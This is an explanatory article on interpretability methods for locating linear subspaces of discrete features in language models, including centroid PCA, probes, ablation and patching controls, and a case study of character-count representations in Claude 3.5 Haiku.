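# Finding linear subspaces for discrete features in language models

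## Discrete features, activations and what counts as evidence

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, from which researchers can recover many simple facts about the text, such as which language it is in, which word has just appeared, and how many characters are in the current line. They usually describe the location of such a fact as a linear subspace, a small set of directions in the space of all the lists the model could produce. Several methods find such subspaces, but they do not always agree, and a subspace that passes one test can fail another, so researchers spend much of their effort checking the subspaces they find.

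### Activations and a line of text

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position the model holds a vector of d numbers, and every layer changes it. An activation is that vector at one layer and one position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

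The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and layers can keep information separate by writing it into different subspaces. The individual coordinates aren't special, because rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. This is a good reason to look for subspaces rather than for meaning in individual coordinates.

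Suppose a document has lines of at most 40 characters, and one line reads "Four score and seven years ago our", which is 34 characters. Adding a space and the next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so the line has to break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts such breaks. The model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the length of the next word, and an estimate of the line width, which it can only infer from earlier lines. Its input consists of token numbers rather than characters.

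A discrete feature is a property of the input with a finite list of values. Examples are the character count (here 1 to 150), the day of the week, with seven values, and the identity of a token, with one value per vocabulary entry. Counts have an order, weekdays have an order that wraps around, and languages have no order, so we should expect to find different shapes for them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

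Most of this research is based on the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that that formulation mixes two claims. One is that each feature takes up a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly, meaning that their vectors add when they are present together and a more intense feature has a longer vector. Olah thought linear behaviour was a much deeper property, since most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

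Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, disputed the one-dimensional claim and kept the additive one. In their version an activation is a sum

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers describing one feature, and the matrix Vᵢ places that list in the d-dimensional space. Few of the terms are non-zero on any given input. The matrices are nearly orthogonal to one another but not exactly so, which lets the model hold many more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this crowding superposition. The same additive picture underlies the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training loss adds the squared error of the rewritten activation to a penalty on the coefficients it uses.

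Engels and colleagues count a multi-dimensional feature as "true" only if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail because they are independent. A set of dog breeds with one direction per breed would also fail, because only one breed is active at a time. Many discrete features may be sets of directions like this, and a subspace that contains the whole set can still be worth finding.

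Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis already has counterexamples if it covers all features, but cannot be refuted if it covers only some, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. They recommend specifying the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data before making any claim. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also treat the hypothesis as a family of claims, and note that a linear representation need not be one-dimensional.

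### Why several dimensions, but not one per value

Suppose the model places the counts from 1 to 150 in order along a straight line. A later layer reads the residual stream through weighted sums of its coordinates, and along a line such a sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat, so it can't peak at 75. The model would need further non-linear steps to respond specifically to counts near 75.

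Giving every count its own orthogonal direction solves this, but it uses up 150 dimensions that other features also need and makes 75 no more similar to 76 than to 150. Gurnee and colleagues call the arrangement inefficient and add that it would not be robust to noise in the model's estimate.

Bending the line into a curve is a compromise. If the counts sit on a circle in two dimensions, each count has a readout, a weighted sum of the two coordinates, that is highest at that count. The weights form a vector pointing from the centre of the circle to the count. But neighbouring counts score almost the same. With 150 evenly spaced points, the readout for 75 gives 76 a score of cos(2π/150), or about 0.999 of the maximum, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more, which moves neighbouring counts further apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six dimensions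 held most of the variation among the average activations for the 150 counts.

Values with no order don't form a curve, but the C points that represent them still span at most C − 1 dimensions once we subtract their common mean. Ten languages, for example, need at most nine dimensions.

### Subspace, projection, rank and offset

A subspace of rank k is the set of all vectors that one can build from k independent directions. Put those directions into the columns of a d × k matrix U, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and U is an orthonormal basis. For an activation h, the k numbers Uᵀh are its coordinates in the subspace, and

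projection of h = UUᵀh

is the point of the subspace closest to h. In three dimensions with rank 1, take U = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (5, 0, 2). The coordinate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, the projection is (1.8, 2.4, 0), and the remainder (3.2, −2.4, 2) is at right angles to U. Rotating the columns of U among themselves leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so a claim about a subspace says nothing about which axes inside it are meaningful.

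Activations rarely cluster around zero, so it often makes sense to centre the subspace on another point μ, usually an average activation. This μ is called the offset, and a subspace with a non-zero offset is affine. The projection becomes μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

The offset matters most when an experimenter deletes a component of an activation. With μ = (1, 1, 1) in the small example, deleting around zero sets the coordinate to 0, while deleting around μ sets it to 1.4, its value at the mean activation. If no real activation has a coordinate near 0, deleting around zero creates an activation unlike any the model normally produces, and that alone may explain any damage.

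### Reading, removing and replacing

Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation, meaning that the feature can be read linearly from the activation, and its use, meaning that the rest of the model's computation depends on it. Probes test for formation, but testing for use requires an intervention.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from activations. On the residual stream after layer 1 of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear regression predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the model may still not represent the count along one line, because the regression needs only one direction along which the count tends to increase, and the representation can wind through other dimensions as the count rises.

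A probe can also score well by memorising a separate answer for each word, if words mostly determine the property. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a control task, in which each word type gets a random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) counts only the difference between the real score and the control score.

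A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the information in different terms. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on Othello moves, where linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Interference from other features may also make a probe fail, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions.

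A probe's weights also don't show where the model writes the feature. Yao and colleagues contrast them with the difference between two average activations. Both are lists of d numbers, but they respond differently to rescaling. If one coordinate of the activations is multiplied by ten, the difference along that coordinate also grows tenfold, but the probe's weight there has to shrink to a tenth to give the same output.

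Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, replacing h with h − UUᵀ(h − μ), and measures the effect on the model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used this kind of removal to test whether a model depends on a linguistic property. A drop in performance shows that something in the subspace mattered on those inputs, but because of superposition it may be another feature that shares the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection to their own ablation, and answer that the character-count subspace is active so often that other features are less likely to share it. The absence of a drop is also inconclusive, since the model may hold a second copy of the feature elsewhere.

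Deleting any k dimensions might do some harm, so the usual control is to delete a random subspace of equal rank and compare the effects. A subspace found by a probe can fail this control. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe found a subspace for distance in small models that match brackets. Removing that subspace at ranks 2, 4 and 8 had no effect on behaviour, while removing random subspaces of the same rank cut accuracy substantially. The result of the comparison can also depend on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, an older method that removes one probe direction after another, with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Random removal hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection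 or LEACE did.

The random-subspace control is a weaker test in wider models. Wang and colleagues' baseline implies that a random subspace of rank k carries, on average, k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional activation. The bracket models had 64 dimensions, so removing a random subspace of rank 8 took away an eighth of the signal. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions it would take away about 0.16%, and removing almost any subspace that the model uses will have a larger effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that in its own experiment, on a stream of that width, the random subspace matched the tested one in rank but carried a much smaller share of the activation, and that there was only one random draw. A better control would also match the share and use many draws.

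Patching replaces the contents of the subspace instead of deleting them. With h from the input under study and h′ from another input, the patched activation is

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

and the offset cancels out. One could take h from a line that is nearly full and h′ from a line that has just begun. If the model stops predicting a line break, the subspace carries the count, or at least something that varies with it. This is a more specific prediction than "performance gets worse". The formula is also quite general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the patching of single neurons as subspace patching along the neurons' axes.

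*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports a task on which a model scored 40.0% without worked examples in its prompt and 66.0% with them. Patching 73 of 4,096 dimensions from the run with examples into the run without them raised accuracy to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy at 40.0%.

Such a result shows that the subspace is sufficient to move the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position* that it does not show that the subspace is necessary or the only route. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the difference between sufficiency and necessity exactly for a simple class of models. The effect of a patch depends on the difference between the two inputs' values, the effect of an ablation depends on the value already present, and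 neither effect limits the other. Suppose a model answers "no" when a sum is negative, and two components each contribute −½. Deleting either one leaves −½, so the answer is still "no", and someone who ran only the ablations would conclude that both components are dispensable. Replacing either one with a contribution of +1 from another input gives +½, which flips the answer.

### Reliable and faithful

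An estimate of a subspace is reliable if it stays nearly the same across new data, contexts and random seeds. A researcher can check this without intervening on the model by estimating the subspace on two separate samples and measuring how much the estimates overlap. If U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases for the two k-dimensional estimates in a d-dimensional activation space, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of U₁ᵀU₂, divided by k. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for unrelated ones.

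Poor overlap may result from too few examples or too low a rank. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets may find different directions for one concept, each a partial view of the same higher-dimensional representation.

A subspace is faithful if the model's own computation uses it for the feature in question. A reliable subspace may not be faithful. In ordinary prose, the number of characters in a line rises with the number of tokens, so the centroid method, which averages activations at each character count, could return the same directions from every fresh sample even if some of them encoded the token count. More data of the same kind would make the estimate steadier but would not separate the two counts. Separating them requires lines with unusually long or short tokens, and then patching activations to test which count affects where the model breaks the line.

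Published claims often go beyond what such tests have shown. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than their evidence supported, though they attributed this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. They also cite model edits that revert when the prompt is paraphrased, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. The intervention, like the estimate, therefore needs to be repeated on new inputs, because a patch that works on one set of prompts is evidence of faithfulness only for those prompts.

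## The centroid method worked through on a small example

The most direct way to find a subspace for a discrete feature is to average the activations for each value of the feature and find the directions in which these averages, called centroids, differ. The method needs labelled examples but no training. In two or three dimensions, the algebra and the main ways the method can fail are simple enough to follow by hand.

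### The recipe

Choose a layer, a kind of token position and a feature with K values. Then:

1. Run the model on many texts and store the activation at each chosen position, together with the value of the feature there.
2. Average the activations for each value separately. This gives K centroids μ₁, …, μ_K, each a list of d numbers.
3. Average the centroids to get μ̄, and subtract μ̄ from each of them.
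4. Put the centred centroids side by side as the columns of a d × K matrix M and compute its singular value decomposition. This standard routine returns directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how widely the centroids spread along them, with a singular value that measures each spread.
5. Keep the first k directions as the basis U. The mean μ̄ can serve as the offset.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to principal component analysis (PCA) of the centroids.

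Suppose the average activation is (1, 0, 4) for English text, (3, 0, 4) for French and (2, 3, 4) for German. The mean of the three is (2, 1, 4), and subtracting it leaves (−1, −1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The squares of the first, second and third coordinates add up to 2, 6 and 0. The products of the first and second coordinates add up to 0, so the leading direction is the second axis, with singular value √6, followed by the first axis, with √2. A rank of 1 keeps 6/8, or 75%, of the squared spread, and a rank of 2 keeps all of it. If we had not subtracted the mean, the leading direction would have been close to (2, 1, 4), which does little to tell the languages apart.

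The centred centroids of three languages span at most two dimensions, because they add up to zero and so each one is minus the sum of the other two. The same reasoning gives the limit of K − 1 dimensions for K centroids.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, build the subspace in a way that looks different. They take the difference between every pair of centroids, stack all the differences into a matrix D, and apply the singular value decomposition to that. Multiplying out the squares shows that, with one column per pair,

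DDᵀ = K · MMᵀ

so the directions and their order are the same, and the singular values are larger by a factor of √K. In the language example the three differences are (2, 0, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (−1, 3, 0). Their squared coordinates add up to 6 and 18, three times the earlier 2 and 6. For 150 character counts there would be 11,175 differences, so centring is the cheaper route to the same answer. Appapogu and colleagues use the mean of all the concept's activations as the offset, which leans towards frequent values, whereas μ̄ weights every value equally.

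Another variant computes the covariance between the activations and a set of 0/1 labels, one for each value. Each value's column is its centroid minus the overall mean, multiplied by how often the value occurs. At full rank the subspace is again the same, but at lower ranks frequent values have more influence on which directions are kept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested five estimators, including this variant and centroid PCA, in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. These two performed similarly on most of their measures.

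Centroids also discard how individual activations scatter. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) applies the method to ordered values and cautions that centroids can lie along a line while the individual tokens do not. If half the activations for one value cluster at (0, 3) and half at (0, −3), their centroid is (0, 0), where there may be no activations.

### The best direction for reading

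The scatter matters even in the simplest case, a feature with two values. Let the activations for the two values have means (0, 0) and (2, 0). Around each mean they follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

which means that each coordinate has variance 1 and that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The centroid difference is (2, 0), along the first axis. To classify a new activation with it, we check whether the first coordinate is above or below 1, the midpoint. Each mean is one standard deviation from that threshold, so 84% of the answers are correct.

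The second coordinate has the same mean for both values, so it is useless by itself, but we can use it to estimate the noise in the first. For the activation (1.3, 1.5), the first coordinate alone suggests the second value. But the second coordinate is 1.5 above its mean, and with this covariance we should expect about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 of upward noise in the first. Subtracting that leaves 0.1, which is much closer to 0 than to 2, so the first value is the better guess.

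This correction is a weighted sum with weights (1, −0.8). It keeps the means 2 apart but reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises accuracy to 95%. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, gives the general formula for these weights, Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the centroid difference. In this example, the weight vector is 39 degrees away from Δ. The weight of −0.8 only cancels noise, since changing the feature doesn't move the second coordinate.

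*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders of brain recordings also often put weight on sources with no relevant signal, to cancel correlated noise. Researchers in that field correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix. In our example, this gives Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which is in the direction of the centroid difference.

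Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the weights for reading a feature the filter, and the direction along which the activation changes with it the pattern. For a feature with two values the pattern is the difference of means. They also put both on one scale with ordinary PCA. Score every direction by its squared correlation with the label, multiplied by the variance along it raised to a power γ. The best direction is the LDA direction at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. As γ grows it approaches the first principal component of all the activations. With equal numbers of both values, the two-value example gives:

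| γ | Method | Direction | Angle to the centroid difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LDA | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 95% |
| 1 | Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| very large | PCA of individual activations | (1, 0.55) | 29° | 75% |

The best direction depends on the purpose. If a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with weights w, changing the feature changes the result by w·Δ, so predicting or imitating that change requires Δ. Fel and colleagues tested the whole range of directions from LDA to PCA on bird photographs in which the background was a misleading cue. They penalised a classifier for depending on a chosen background direction. With the LDA direction, accuracy on the group of images it classified worst was only about 61–63%. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell again towards PCA. Several directions, including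 the difference of means, therefore worked about equally well, and Fel and colleagues preferred the difference of means for its simple formula.

### Principal components of probe weights

With more than two values, a linear probe has one set of weights per value. Appapogu and colleagues include a method that takes the leading singular directions of the matrix of these weights as the subspace. This subspace is tilted, as in the two-value example, because for Gaussian noise with a shared covariance Σ, the best weights for a value are Σ⁻¹ times its centroid.

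The probe and PCA of the centroids can also rank the directions differently. Suppose four values have centroids at (±5, ±0.5), and the noise is independent in the two coordinates, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second. Along each axis, the distance between centroids equals the standard deviation of the noise (10 on the first axis, 1 on the second), so both axes are equally good for reading. PCA of the centroids ranks the first axis higher. The probe's weights are (±0.05, ±0.5), so their leading component is the second axis. The two methods return the same plane at rank 2, but perpendicular directions at rank 1.

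Multiplying the weights by Σ before the decomposition would undo this. But in 4,096 dimensions Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse. The centroid method has the practical advantage of not requiring Σ.

As one would expect from this algebra, Naowarat and colleagues found that in the text model BERT and the speech model HuBERT, subspaces from logistic regression and LDA were the best for reading a concept, but a fresh probe could still read much of it from the remaining dimensions. In the two-value example, removing the LDA direction leaves the centroids 1.25 apart, so a new probe would reach 68% accuracy, while removing the centroid difference makes the centroids coincide. They didn't test generative language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of model.

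### The mean difference in *The Geometry of Truth*

Interpretability researchers usually trace the mean-difference direction to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark studied it systematically, though they were not the first to use it, and they credit earlier work with shifting activations along such a direction. They asked whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", along one direction.

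They argue against logistic regression with another form of the two-value example. If another feature varies along a direction that isn't at right angles to truth, the probe tilts to reduce the interference. They proved that for Gaussian data with equal covariance, logistic regression gives Σ⁻¹Δ, the LDA direction. They therefore proposed using Δ as the feature's direction and correcting by Σ⁻¹ only when classifying new data of the same kind.

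To compare the directions, they gave the model a prompt with two labelled statements about Spanish words, followed by a third for it to label TRUE or FALSE. When the third was false, they added the candidate direction to a few of the activations. A score of 0 means the model's answer didn't change, and 1 means it became as confident in TRUE as it was for true statements. With directions estimated from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13, although the probes classified these statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55. Logistic regression did better in that model for the opposite change, from true to false, scoring 0.99 against 0.89.

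Some of the gap in the smaller model may come from how they set the step size. They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. In the two-value example, this rule gives the LDA direction a step of (1.22, −0.98). That step moves the activation only 61% of the way from one centroid to the other along the first axis, and moves it almost as far along the second, where the feature has no effect.

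*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the mean difference with the weights of a linear classifier in image models, using features the researchers could control. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and recorded how the activations changed. At every convolutional layer of one network, on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the measured change than the classifier's weights were, although the classifier was better at separating images with and without the feature. The measured change is itself a difference of activations, so this test favours the mean difference to some extent.

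Not every paper makes this distinction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classes both the mean difference and the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, as "geometry-oriented" probes. It treats the normal vector of a separating hyperplane as the truth direction. By the argument above, that vector is a filter, and it can point well away from the difference between the means.

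### Sampling error

So far the centroids have been exact. A real centroid is an average of n examples, and if the examples are independent and each coordinate has variance 1, the error in each coordinate has variance 1/n. The errors in d coordinates combine, as in Pythagoras's theorem, to a typical length of

√(d/n)

In 4,096 dimensions, a centroid from 100 examples is off by a length of about 6.4, and one from 10,000 examples by 0.64.

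If the true centroids are 2 apart, 100 examples per value are far too few. The errors in the two estimated centroids combine to a length of about 9, so the estimated difference is typically 78 degrees from the true one. The estimated direction would still classify almost all of the 200 examples correctly, because their noise went into the averages, but only about 59% of new examples. With 10,000 examples per value, the angle shrinks to 24 degrees and accuracy on new examples rises to 82%, close to the 84% that the exact direction would reach.

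For this reason, Naowarat and colleagues use three separate sets of data, one to estimate the subspace, one to train the probe that reads from it, and one to test the probe. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to have similar activations, so 10,000 tokens from ten documents may provide much less information than 10,000 independent examples. All the tokens from a document should go into the same set.

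A split-half check shows whether there are enough examples by comparing the estimates from two random halves of the documents. In our example, the two estimated differences would have a cosine of about 0.05 with 100 examples per value in each half, and about 0.83 with 10,000. Both estimates contain errors, so each is closer to the true direction than to the other estimate. Each estimate's cosine with the true direction is roughly the square root of the cosine between the two estimates, or about 0.22 with 100 examples and 0.91 with 10,000.

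We need principal angles to compare subspaces of higher rank. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to k angles. Their cosines are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, and the average of the squared cosines is the overlap defined in the previous section. Two planes that share one direction and differ by 60 degrees in the other have cosines of 1 and 0.5 and an overlap of 0.625. The cosines show that one of the estimate's two directions is reliable, which we couldn't see from the overlap alone.

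Principal angles treat all k directions alike, even if the first has most of the variance and the last is mostly noise. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025), a study of speech models, takes variance into account by measuring how much of it is left in one feature's centroid subspace after removing another feature's subspace. The same measure would work for comparing subspaces computed from two halves of a dataset.

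Noise also makes the rank harder to choose. Sampling errors push the centroids apart in all K − 1 available dimensions, so the later singular values don't fall to zero even when the feature occupies only two dimensions. One way to set a cutoff is to shuffle the labels, rerun the recipe, and keep only the directions whose singular values clearly exceed those from the shuffled labels. Another is to keep the directions that recur in both halves.

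Neither check covers values missing from the data. This is no problem for weekdays, because the data can include all seven, but it can include only a sample of languages or speakers. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people and tested it on 40 others, and none of the five estimators captured the new speakers' identities well. With the best estimator, raising the number of people to 1,172 while keeping 40 dimensions helped only a little. Adding dimensions helped more, but the subspace then also captured information about speech sounds.

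### Confounding and balance

The character and token counts in the previous section were an example of confounding, which more data cannot fix. Suppose 30% of the examples for one value and 70% of those for the other come from computer code, and code shifts every activation by 3 in some direction at right angles to the feature. The centroid difference then gains 3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.2 in the code direction. If the true difference is 2, the estimate becomes (2, 1.2), which is 31 degrees off, and a split-half check would not reveal the error.

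Balancing the groups corrects this. For each value, we average the code examples and the other examples separately, then average the two results. The centroids become (0, 1.5) and (2, 1.5), and their difference is (2, 0) again. This recovers the feature's direction exactly if code shifts both values by the same amount. If the feature has a different direction in code, the result is the average of the two directions. Balancing also requires knowing about the second property.

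In Marks and Tegmark's data, the obvious candidate for a confound was how likely a piece of text is, because true statements about cities also tend to be more probable. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85. For negated statements, such as that a city is not in some country, the correlation was −0.63, so adding them weakens the confound. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding them raised the mean difference's score for making the model treat false statements as true from 0.77 to 0.85. But when they added "x is smaller than y" statements to "x is larger than y" statements, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.26, which they could not explain. They also computed a mean difference from non-factual text with likely or unlikely final words, and it scored 0.70. They suggest this is because truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the test statements. If so, the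 0.77 from city statements alone is weak evidence for a direction specific to truth.

Matched examples make a dataset easier to balance. If every problem appears in every language, each language centroid averages over the same problems, so their content cancels when one centroid is subtracted from another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also uses translated problems but runs PCA on individual activations rather than centroids. Differences between problems would dominate that PCA, so the paper first subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem.

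Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested whether models represent a piece of reasoning in the same way in prose, code and mathematics. They took 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and wrote three instances of each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. This gave a fully balanced dataset of 324 texts. In five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters, they computed a centroid for each concept by averaging the last token's activation over all its forms and instances, and kept 10 of the 17 possible dimensions as a "format-agnostic" subspace. As a control, they applied the same method to the six form centroids, which gave five dimensions.

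They then correlated the distances between the activations of all pairs of texts with an ideal pattern, in which texts about the same concept are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, this correlation was at most 0.165 in the full activation space and 0.368 in the concept subspace. The equivalent correlation for surface form fell from 0.525 to 0.015. In the control subspace, the correlations were 0.634 for form and −0.007 for concept. Balance alone doesn't guarantee this separation, since it only stops the forms from shifting the concept centroids. The forms could still have varied along the same directions as the concepts.

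However, each concept centroid is the average of only 18 texts. If each of the 4,096 dimensions had unit variance, the error in a centroid would have a length of about 15. The correlations also come from the same texts as the centroids. Yuan and Su ran a fairer test by estimating the subspace from nine concepts and evaluating it on the other nine. The correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was then 0.31, still well above the correlation in the full space, though a subspace could achieve some of that gain just by leaving out surface form.

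They chose ten dimensions because the correlation levelled off, from 0.265 with one dimension to 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with all 17. Ten dimensions also held 85–87% of the spread among the concept centroids, but noise alone could produce much of that share. Noise of equal size in every direction would give around 60%, and noise in real activations is usually concentrated in fewer directions, which would raise the share further.

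It is less clear that the models use this subspace. Yuan and Su patched its ten coordinates from one form of a concept into another form of it, and 90–96% of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Patching the ten leading principal components of all activations preserved only 60–74%. But patching ten random directions preserved about 99%, because a patch that has no effect scores 100% on this measure. In all five models, the 95% interval reported for the main result also excludes the estimate itself. For GPT-2 XL, the estimate is 0.904 and the interval is 0.82 to 0.89. A much better test would be to take the ten coordinates from a different concept and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

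## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The number of characters in a line has many possible values with a natural order, so its centroids should form a curve. In a line-breaking study published in October 2025 and archived in January 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for this curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested whether the model uses it to determine where a line ends.

### The task and the label

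Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed the newlines, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within k characters, for k from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. Haiku adapts to all these widths, and by the third line it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability. The label for each token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own.

The interventions used a prompt with an implicit width of 50, whose last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model predicts a newline. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model continues it.

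Using text wrapped at several widths separates the number of characters used from the number remaining. At a single width, the two always add up to the same number, so either label would give the same centroids, in opposite order. Mixing widths introduces a milder confound, because a line can't be longer than its width. A count of 10 occurs at every width, while a count of 148 occurs only in text wrapped at 150. If the model also stores the width at these tokens, the centroids for high counts will contain some of that information. Using only counts up to 80 and widths from 80 upwards would avoid this by giving every centroid the same mixture of widths.

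### Six dimensions from 150 centroids

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The centred averages could have spanned 149 dimensions, but the first six components captured 95% of their variance. The averages follow a helix-like curve in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the other three.

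The curve spans six dimensions, but the count alone gives the position along it. Researchers call such a shape a manifold. Projecting a new activation into the six dimensions and finding the nearest point on the curve gives an estimate of the count. Gurnee and colleagues treat the length of the projection as the model's confidence in its estimate.

When a feature is ordered, the shape formed by its centroids also gives some evidence about sampling error. Errors in different centroids are largely independent, so with too little data, neighbouring centroids would be displaced in unrelated directions and wouldn't form a smooth curve. A smooth curve doesn't rule out the confound with width, because the mixture of widths also changes gradually as the count rises.

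### Ten features, 150 probes and one regression

The researchers began with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rather than with centroids. They averaged each feature's activation at each count and found ten features whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and for most counts, two are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count rises. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten features alone, the averages stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

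*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) calls this arrangement tiling. The alternative is a small group of features that are all active along the whole curve and together span its subspace. An autoencoder can tile a curve once it has more features for the curve than the curve's subspace has dimensions, and here it has ten features for six dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture of the two arrangements, with redundant features that varied in selectivity. They also note that different tilings can describe the same curve equally well, which may be why autoencoders often learn different features when researchers retrain them.

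The character-count features seem more stable than that. Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because the start of the line gives the tiling a fixed end. But some features had split. Of three that cover counts of roughly 20 to 45, one is active at all line widths, one mainly in wide text, and one mainly near the end of the line. So at least some of these features carry information about the width as well as the count, and averaging over all examples with the same count would hide this.

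The third description uses probes. Gurnee and colleagues trained a 150-way logistic regression after layer 1, with one set of weights per count, and its typical error was 5 characters. Six principal components captured 82% of the variance among the 150 weight vectors, compared with 95% for the centroids. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the representation has more than six dimensions. As the previous section showed, probe weights are centroids multiplied by the inverse of the noise covariance. This multiplication enlarges directions with little noise, so it can spread the variance over more components.

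The linear regression, with an R² of 0.985, is about as accurate. If every width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33, and an R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of about 4 characters. The errors alone therefore give no reason to prefer six dimensions to a single line. The evidence against a line comes from the centroids, because if they lay along one, a single principal component would hold nearly all their variance.

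### Why the curve ripples

The cosine similarity between two centroids is high for neighbouring counts, becomes negative as the counts get further apart, and then becomes positive again. In a heat map of all pairs, this appears as faint stripes parallel to the diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing, and also found it in the probe weights and the feature directions.

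They explain it with points on a circle, which is simpler because a circle has no ends. Suppose we want 150 unit vectors, one per point, each similar to its close neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. In 150 dimensions this is easy, and the matrix of similarities is a narrow band along the diagonal with zeros elsewhere. To get the best approximation in five dimensions, we keep the five leading eigenvectors of that matrix. Each row of the matrix is the previous row shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are waves. The first five are a constant, a sine and cosine that go round the circle once, and a sine and cosine that go round it twice.

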